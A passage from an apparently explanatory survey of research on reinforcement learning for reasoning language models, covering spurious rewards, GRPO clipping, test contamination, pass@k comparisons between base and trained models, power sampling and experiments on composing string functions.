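Even a reward for wrong answers might favour coherent solutions over rambling or broken ones. The team chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. To earn the reward, the model still had to work through the problem and state a plausible result. This explanation does not work for rewards assigned by coin toss.

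Other model families did not benefit in the same way. OLMo2, a predecessor of OLMo 3, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models usually stayed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards. Shao and colleagues warned that many papers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models, which seem to improve with nearly any reward.

The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

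### How a random reward could have a direction

A reward decided by a coin toss, like a baseline, has no average effect on the plain REINFORCE update. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards under GRPO to its safeguard, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed too much.

Suppose the safeguard lets a token's probability move to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its value at sampling. A token that starts at 90% can rise to at most 100%, which is only 1.11 times its original value, so the safeguard never blocks an upward push. If chance updates lower it below 72%, the safeguard blocks further downward pushes but not upward ones. A token that starts at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, and above that only downward pushes get through. The safeguard therefore limits chance gains for rare tokens but not for very common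 ones, which strengthens the model's existing preferences.

Training with spurious rewards helps if the model's preferred approach happens to be a good one. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to answer mathematics problems by writing Python code and working out the result in text, although it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it.

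The shift towards code can explain only part of the gain, however. At the original accuracies, using code in 90% of responses would raise overall accuracy from 49.4% to

0.9 × 60.9% + 0.1 × 28.0% = 57.6%

and using it every time would raise it to 60.9%. The model trained on coin tosses scored about 71%. Its accuracy within at least one of the two groups must also have increased.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the safeguard, known as clipping, a smaller role. On its account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different choices. That can make a model more decisive without making its choices better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a related view that attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. On this view, the clipping bias is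 too small to carry a learning signal, and models outside the Qwen family can benefit too.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's pretraining text. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

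Being able to complete a problem is strong evidence that the model has seen it, but doesn't prove that it remembers the answer. Leaked problems would explain why the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, but not, by themselves, why random updates should make the model better at using what it remembers. The clipping bias could explain that improvement, since the model already tends to write solutions it has memorised, so the two explanations are compatible.

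Some of the improvement may instead reflect an initial score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's base models do much worse when the question appears in the official chat template, the standard wrapping for a conversation. An initial score measured that way understates what the model can do, and training may only help it cope with the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that adding irrelevant text to the question improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If this figure is in percentage points, like the group's others, it is nearly as large as the gain from coin tosses.

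*Exploration vs Exploitation* responds to the charge of contamination by noting that none of the datasets it used for reinforcement learning appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have seen the test problems, and a list of sources might not reveal copies of a problem elsewhere on the web.

An experiment without real problems provides better evidence that leaks are not the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. According to the paper, the instruction can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. If so, training can make an existing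 ability easier to use even without correct rewards or familiar problems.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, but concludes that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, says that gains from random rewards need not reflect new reasoning skills, and recommends using such rewards as a control in other experiments. A method that improves Qwen's score by 20 points on an old test may have taught it no more than random rewards would.

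Random rewards worked, but correct rewards did better on every test described here, and their advantage was clearest on new problems.

### How much prior exposure a skill needs

Outsiders can only guess what text models such as Qwen and Llama were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by making all the text themselves. They trained small models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems and worked solutions. In each problem, some quantities depend on others through basic arithmetic, and the number of operations determines the difficulty. The same calculation can appear as a story about animals in a zoo, teachers in a school or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if every required step and the final answer were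 right.

In their first experiment, the team pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train it on problems from different ranges. On problems within the original range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, so the model became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, where it had scored close to zero. In the best case, pass@128 rose by 42 percentage points. Training only on problems with 17 to 20 operations hardly improved the model's reward.

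Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the model's "edge of competence". Pretraining affects which problems fall in that range. They varied the share of pretraining problems with more than about seven operations. Reinforcement learning helped most when that share was 20%, adding over 22 points to pass@128 on the hardest problems. With a larger share, the model started out better and had less to gain.

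The team also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to learn from worked solutions, but mostly of the kind it will soon have to find for itself. With the same total computation, mid-training plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. The model did well on those problems only when most of the computation went to reinforcement learning, but it solved slightly easier ones more reliably in a single attempt when most went to mid-training. Gandhi and colleagues' extra pretraining for Llama was a form of mid-training, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training may be why Qwen models respond so well to rewards.

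Another experiment measured how much exposure to a subject a model needs. The pretraining text covered zoo problems thoroughly, with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text and had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

With 0% or 0.1%, the models failed to learn the school problems. With 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, ten times as many as in any school problem they had seen in pretraining. They could combine the vocabulary of the short school problems with the longer methods they had learned from the zoo. Their correct solutions to short problems mostly copied the structure of zoo solutions, while those to longer ones more often had new structures. (A later section looks more closely at whether reinforcement learning can combine known skills.)

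If the shares refer to tokens, one per cent is about 100 million tokens, far more than a few demonstrations. It also wasn't enough unless reinforcement learning included school problems too. When they made up 1% or less of that stage, the model hardly improved on them, but at around 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points. Its performance on zoo problems held up even when reinforcement learning used only school problems.

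The required share also depends on how many operations the examples involve. In a further experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pretraining text but had from 2 to 20 operations. After reinforcement learning, the model did well on school problems even when it had practised only on zoo problems. The same 0.1% had been too little when all the examples were short.

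## Trained models against their base models: new ability or better selection

Random rewards mostly made models do more of what they already did, and correct rewards might work the same way. If a base model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts and the trained model solves it in 50 of 100, training has made the model more reliable at something it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning this explains by giving base models and trained models many attempts at the same problems.

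### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

The team compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families to versions that other groups had trained with GRPO. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k up to 128 on easier tests such as MATH-500 and up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models were well ahead. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The pattern was the same on programming tests and on problems with pictures.

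The trained models also solved few problems that their base models missed. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

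| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. But training does not always lower pass@256. When the team compared six training algorithms, three produced models that slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and all six did on MATH-500.

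Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model could predict the trained model's text. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses about the same probability per token as its own most typical responses. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k.

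Their explanation is that the base model's usual output guides exploration. Text that differs greatly from that output is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training stays close to what the model already writes.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

Suppose half the problems in a test can be solved only with approach A, which succeeds on them 75% of the time, and the other half only with approach B, which succeeds on them 10% of the time. The model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, so it uses A equally often on both. Before training, it uses A in 80% of its attempts. Since A earns more reward on average, training raises that share, in this example to 99%.

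| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that use A | 80% | 99% |
| Success rate on A's problems | 60% | 74% |
| Success rate on B's problems | 2% | 0.1% |
| pass@1 | 31% | 37% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |
| pass@5,000 | 100% | 99.7% |

In 256 attempts, the original model uses B about 51 times, which is nearly always enough to solve one of B's problems. The trained model uses B only two or three times, although its score with 5,000 attempts shows that it is no worse at B than before. If the network could learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart, the same rewards would favour B on B's problems, and both measures would rise.

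This narrowing is known as a loss of diversity. The reward depends on whether an attempt succeeds, not on whether it differs from the others, so the basic update does nothing to preserve a second approach once the first gets more reward. Even when two approaches are equally good, chance can lead the model to favor one, and the update does not correct the imbalance.

Making the trained model's choices more random does not undo the effect. Yue and colleagues raised its temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens, until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly at large k but remained below the base model's. Presumably a higher temperature adds randomness everywhere, including at steps that should have little, and does little to restore any particular approach the model now rarely uses. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead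 of 8 also raised pass@128 a little.

### Sharpening a base model without training it

If reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model, making likely responses still more likely, then a direct way of sharpening should work too. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without changing any weights. They sampled from the *power distribution*, which raises the probability p(y) of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

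p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature applies the same formula to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model has four possible responses. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of 40%, while the other three begin with "Try" and have 20% each. The power distribution raises the first response to 84%. Lowering the temperature by the same factor cuts it to 16%, because "Try" is the more likely first word, at 60%. The power distribution favours an opening that leads to one very likely solution over an opening that leads to many unlikely ones.

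Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du used an approximate method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts from a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities of the two versions and decides partly at random which to keep, favouring the more likely one. Repeating this many times brings the results close to the power distribution. The procedure needs no answer key, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

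The table shows accuracy on a single final answer. The GRPO versions had trained on problems from the same collection as MATH-500. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
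| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. It also kept the variety that GRPO lost. On MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than the GRPO model's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, lowering the temperature alone produced two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, so much of the gap between the base model and the trained one came from the randomness of ordinary sampling. MATH-500 problems also probably leaked into Qwen2.5's pretraining text, which may have helped power sampling, because it favours highly probable solutions, including memorised ones.

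*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later version of the method that runs 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the base model's next-token predictions are uncertain.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. On the AIME, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would answer a given problem correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such lucky answers inflate the base models' scores at large k. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

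One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by a variant of GRPO, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge every chain of thought several times. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k. But when an answer counted only if its reasoning was also judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. Its lead was especially large on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the base model.

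Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers, provided that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. This is the earlier two-strategy example with correct reasoning as strategy A. Even after 180 training steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, a substantial share of its right answers still relied on faulty reasoning.

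The objection weakens the AIME evidence more than the programming evidence. It is nearly impossible for a program to pass a whole suite of tests by luck, and the base models caught up on programming too. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on the AIME. They found at least one sound solution for five of six problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For the trained model, they found at least one for four of six.

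Six problems are too few to settle the matter. The automatic judge had also learned from the solutions of a model trained by reinforcement learning, so it may be more lenient towards reasoning in that style. The trained model's advantage depended on the test. On MATH-500, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

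### Longer and more varied training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues comes from *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models really began to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. Longer training alone is probably not enough, since pass@256 kept falling as Yue and colleagues trained their model for longer on mathematics.

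Other experiments have found gains at large k. Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported statistically significant improvements in pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on a programming test. GRPO also raised pass@128 in the previous section's experiments with artificial word problems. *PRISM* (2026) tracked programming problems on which an 8-billion-weight model had a pass rate of zero before reinforcement learning, and found that the rate rose steadily during training.

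*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports increases in pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The training gives each model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what it can solve, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. Some of the gain in pass@256 therefore comes from the teacher, as in distillation.

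These results are evidence that reinforcement learning can sometimes raise pass@k at large k, but they don't establish how often it does so without a teacher.

### Borrowing 4% of the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the improvement inside individual responses. (This is not the group that trained models on zoo and school problems.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then gave the base model different kinds of help and measured how much of this 9.3-point gain each kind recovered.

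The main experiment uses the base and trained models together to generate a single text. Before each token, both models process the text so far, and the program compares the next token to which each assigns the highest probability. If the two tokens match, the base model samples the next token as usual. If they differ, the program adds the trained model's most likely token.

The program used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average response. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The borrowed tokens also changed the rest of the text, because the base model had to continue from each one. The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

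The first borrowed token was always "Alright". The trained model typically opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating immediately. The table compares different kinds of help.

| Help given to the base model | pass@1 | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | None |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
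| "Alright", then the base model's own favourite token at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's favourite token at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |

A single word therefore recovered about a third of the gain, presumably by leading the base model to talk through the problem at length. The trained model's choices after that word added another 5.2 points.

The words most often associated with reflection did not help when the team inserted them by rule. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" when it was about to start a new heading after a formula cut pass@1 to 4.5%. In a related test, all 282 responses that received six or more forced "Waits" were wrong, although the trained model writes the word about 5.7 times per response. The trained model writes "Wait" where there is something to reconsider, but a fixed rule can also insert it into a solution that is going well.

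Power sampling did poorly in this study, although it had nearly matched GRPO in Karan and Du's. On the AIME it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and on MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain for the three models tested. Part of the difference is that Zhang and colleagues' baseline already sampled from the base model at a fairly low temperature. The length of AIME solutions also caused problems. With power sampling, the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. The result shows a limit of this sampler within 8,192 tokens, and a better approximation to the power distribution might do more.

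### More attempts for the hybrid

The team next compared the three models at larger numbers of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models followed the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and the trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts. The hybrid solved 6.1 points more than the trained model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It led the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the lead could be due to chance. The team graded only final answers, so lucky guesses may have raised all three models' scores.

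The hybrid kept much of the base model's variety. In 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. Alternating between the two models did not have the same effect. When the team used the trained model for 92% of responses and the base model for the rest, pass@1 matched the hybrid's, but pass@256 was only 61.5%.

The hybrid can thus keep most of the gain in accuracy without the full loss of diversity. It takes a lot of compute, because it runs two models for every token and one of them must first be trained with reinforcement learning.

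### Knowing how to reason and choosing when

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) offers one interpretation of such findings, in which the base model can already check a result or set a subgoal, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

To test this, the team sorted sentences from trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the activity they produced inside the network. For each kind they found a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's internal activity, makes the model more likely to produce that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes all the text, while the trained model's activity determines when to apply a vector and which one.

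For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid recovered an average of 76% of the improvement on three mathematics tests while steering about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation can also teach it new kinds of step. Control experiments on two of the models support the importance of timing and choice, since the full method recovered about 77% of the gain and a randomly chosen vector only 20% to 28%.

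For the larger models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, the hybrid did worse than the average, recovering only about half to three-fifths of the improvement on the two harder tests. The team also fitted the steering vectors to the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry some of what that model learned. For the models that learned by imitation, the team acknowledges that the low figure could reflect a limit of the vectors rather than new kinds of reasoning.

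Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support this view. The damage done by badly placed "Waits" fits the idea that timing matters. But the trained model contributed what to write as well as where to intervene. When the base model used its own most probable token at the same positions, it gained only 1.5 of the 5.2 points that the trained model's tokens added. In the successful responses the team examined, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re".

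In a long solution, it is also hard to separate better selection from a new ability. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 70% of the time. It completes the proof in 0.7²⁰ of its attempts, or about one in 1,250, so its pass@256 is 18%. If training raises the success rate of each decision to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. This looks like a new ability if we judge by whole proofs, which the base model almost never completed, even though training only made the model more reliable at decisions it already usually got right.

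### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a base model solves a problem in 256 attempts with sound reasoning, it could already produce the solution without further training. Yue and colleagues showed this for many problems that had seemed to require a trained model. Failure is harder to interpret. When a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual 95% standard, and after 1,024 failures it could still be as high as about 0.3%. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so whether a solution lies outside a model's support, the range of responses it has a realistic chance of producing, depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

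Pass@k also depends on the size of the task. In Karpathy's Pong example, a beginner wins 12% of points. The beginner and an expert both have a pass@256 of practically 100% for winning a single point, so by the sceptics' reasoning, training the beginner into an expert would add no ability. But winning a match takes 21 points, and if the points are independent, the beginner wins about one match in a billion. Measured by matches, nearly all of the expert's ability is new. Karpathy's network clearly did acquire a strategy, and pass@k on single points would not have shown it.

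Pass@k counts only solved problems, so a trained model could solve the same problems as its base model in a different way and get the same score. Yue and colleagues tried to detect such differences by measuring the probability the base model gives the trained model's text, but they averaged over all the tokens in a response. If the base model gives 96% of the tokens a probability of 0.95 and the other 4% a probability of 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.89. The few decisions that Zhang and colleagues found to matter most would barely affect such an average.

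A fall in pass@256 is equally ambiguous, because the model may have lost a skill or, as in the example with approaches A and B, may still have it but seldom use it. Zhang and colleagues' hybrid, which borrowed choices from a trained model, scored higher than that model at 256 attempts, so a trained model's score at large k can understate how useful its choices are. The fall still matters to anyone who plans to sample many answers and keep the best.

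Contest problems are a poor test of whether training adds a new ability, because the base models already solve most of them at least occasionally. The comparison is more informative on problems the starting model almost never solves, even in many attempts, as in the experiments with string functions and Manufactoria puzzles.

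## String functions: combining known skills into a new one

Contest problems draw on many skills at once, and outsiders rarely know which ones a model learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that avoids both difficulties. They first taught a language model simple operations on strings of characters, then tested whether it could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one operation to the result of another.

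### Two stages of training

The team wrote 25 functions that do things like reverse a string, remove its vowels or double every character. Each function has a name, such as func_16, that doesn't indicate what it does.

In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems that each used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The team kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 116,000 examples. Later prompts didn't include the definitions either, so the model had to remember what a function such as func_16 does.

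In the second stage, most of the training used pairs of functions. Suppose func_16 removes adjacent repeated characters and func_15 puts brackets around each character. To work out func_15(func_16("tiheass")), the model has to start with the inner function:

1. func_16 turns "tiheass" into "tiheas".
2. func_15 turns "tiheas" into "«t»«i»«h»«e»«a»«s»".

In the opposite order, the answer would contain "«s»" twice, because the brackets would separate the two s's before func_16 could merge them. The model therefore needs to know both functions, apply them in the right order and pass the first result to the second. The reward is 1 if the final string is exactly right and 0 otherwise.

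The team used only some of the functions in the second stage and tested the model on combinations of the others. The model had learned the others in the first stage but had never practised combining them, so it could not succeed by memorising pairs.

### Results on longer chains

The table compares three kinds of second-stage training, all from the same starting model.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
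|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on a mixture of single functions and pairs worked about as well as training on pairs alone. In both cases, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never practised on more than two.

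Reinforcement learning on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If the model had applied two functions in turn with that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, so it lacked something other than knowledge of the functions.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found a similar difference with 24 of the functions. They fine-tuned a model on solutions to three-function problems, then gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single operations or three-function problems. Accuracy on new four-function problems rose from 4.8% to 14.8% with single operations and to 42.6% with three-function problems.

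This may explain a negative result in mathematics. According to *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded the model for combining them.

### Why fine-tuning on correct solutions did worse

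The fine-tuning in the table was rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. The team ran six rounds, with new attempts from the updated model each time, but accuracy barely improved after the first round.

This result is surprising because rejection fine-tuning matches plain REINFORCE if the model makes new attempts before every small update. But the two procedures in this experiment differed in several ways.

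One difference is that the reinforcement learning used new attempts at each of its roughly 600 steps, while the fine-tuning collected new attempts only six times. Suppose the model has a habit of ignoring the outer function. On func_16(func_15("tiheass")), this habit gives the right answer, because func_16 has nothing to remove once func_15 has added the brackets. Fine-tuning then treats the response as a good example for the whole round. With frequent new attempts, responses that use both functions gradually displace the habit because they succeed more often.

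Reinforcement learning also used the failed responses, which rejection fine-tuning discards. GRPO makes failed responses less likely, so it discourages the model from ignoring the outer function whenever doing so gives a wrong answer.

The two methods also weight problems differently. Suppose the model solves an easy pair in 15 of 16 attempts and a hard pair in 1 of 16. Rejection fine-tuning trains on 15 examples from the easy pair and one from the hard pair. GRPO gives each success on the easy pair an advantage of 0.26 and the one success on the hard pair an advantage of 3.87. Since 15 × 0.26 is about 3.9, the successes on the two pairs carry equal total weight in GRPO.

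(The main text names GRPO as the algorithm, while the appendix names DAPO, a later variant that calculates advantages in the same way.)

Yuan and colleagues found that practice on pairs was not enough by itself and that more rounds of fine-tuning did not help. They did not separately test the effects of old attempts, discarded failures and weighting, and the learning rates also differed by a factor of 20. So the experiment shows that this fine-tuning recipe did much worse, but not which part of it was responsible.

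Another explanation, from Kong and colleagues, is that worked solutions show each operation only alongside its usual neighbours, so a model can reproduce the solutions without learning that the operations are separate. In one of their experiments, a model fine-tuned on combinations of two and three functions solved 91% of the pairs it had trained on but only 30% of new pairs. Reinforcement learning raised those figures to 99% and 67%. In their theory, reward increases the frequency of a useful step in proportion to Δp(1−p), just as it increases the preference for strategy A in the earlier two-strategy example.

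Fine-tuning can teach composition in other settings. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a supervised warm-up on combined functions brought a model to about 40% on chains of four, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning on the same chains stayed below 3% even with twice as many training tokens, presumably because correct attempts were too rare.

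### From misread problems to slips in execution

To see what had changed, Yuan and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort responses to three-function problems by type of error. Before the second stage, the model being trained ignored the composition more than 50% of the time and misunderstood it more than 35% of the time. Reinforcement learning on single functions and fine-tuning on pairs of functions left this pattern much the same.

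After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the composition. It answered 28.1% of the problems correctly, and its most common error, at 55%, was to get the nesting right but make a mistake in one of the functions.

In one published example, the models had to interleave "vptqj" with "nar", remove the vowels from "xbh" and join the two results. The right answer is "vnpatrqjxbh". The starting model made a mistake interleaving the first two strings and then stopped. The model trained on single functions interleaved them correctly but also skipped the remaining steps. The model trained on pairs of functions completed every step.

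The model trained on pairs still made mistakes in its reasoning. On another problem, it had to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter and alternate lower and upper case. It removed the vowels correctly but then doubled all five original letters. It later corrected the mistake by doubling only the remaining letters, which gave the right answer, "hHtTkK". Some of its improvement may therefore come from checking its work, as in the DeepSeek and o3 examples, as well as from reading the nesting correctly.

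### Transfer to Countdown

The team next tested whether the skill would help on Countdown, the puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used to compare base models. Some models first learned Countdown's basic skills by fine-tuning, but none had any other training on the puzzle, including reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Countdown and string basics | About 17% |
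| The same, plus reinforcement learning on single string functions | About 20% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on single functions and pairs | 35% |

On puzzles with four numbers, the model that had practised on pairs solved about 6%, and the other two solved almost none. A model that had learned the string functions but not the Countdown basics failed completely, even after the same reinforcement learning on pairs.

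Yuan and colleagues call what transferred a "meta-skill" for using existing knowledge. The experiment doesn't show exactly what this skill consists of. Countdown requires a search through possible expressions, whereas a string problem specifies every operation, so the model might have learned to keep intermediate results in order, or just to work longer and check more often.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied models that did train on Countdown with reinforcement learning. To separate combining skills from writing longer solutions, they grouped solutions by the structure of the expression. For example, (a + b) × (c − d) has one operation on each side of the multiplication, while a − (b × (c + d)) nests its operations one inside another. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers and to produce structures that had not appeared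 in training. They mastered balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones and remained weak on those with most of the operations on the right, so solutions of the same length can differ in how hard they are to put together.

### The reranking illusion

The sceptics' main evidence is that base models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on problems with one or two functions, which their starting model could usually solve given enough attempts. On problems with three or more functions, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. With five functions, the lead grew from about 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

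They argue that an average over easy and hard problems can hide such a gain, an effect they call the "reranking illusion". In an invented example, a test has 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones. The table shows the share solved in 1,024 attempts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 100% | 97% |
| Hard problems | 5% | 30% |
| All problems | 90.5% | 90.3% |

The model now solves six times as many hard problems, but its overall score has fallen slightly because it lost some variety on the easy ones.

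The choice of training problems matters too. The model that practised only on single functions had a pass@k trend similar to the starting model's at almost every depth. If researchers had tested only that model, they might have concluded that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can do.

The argument explains how a benchmark can miss new skills, but the losses that Yue and colleagues measured at large k are still real.

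### How better steps make long chains possible

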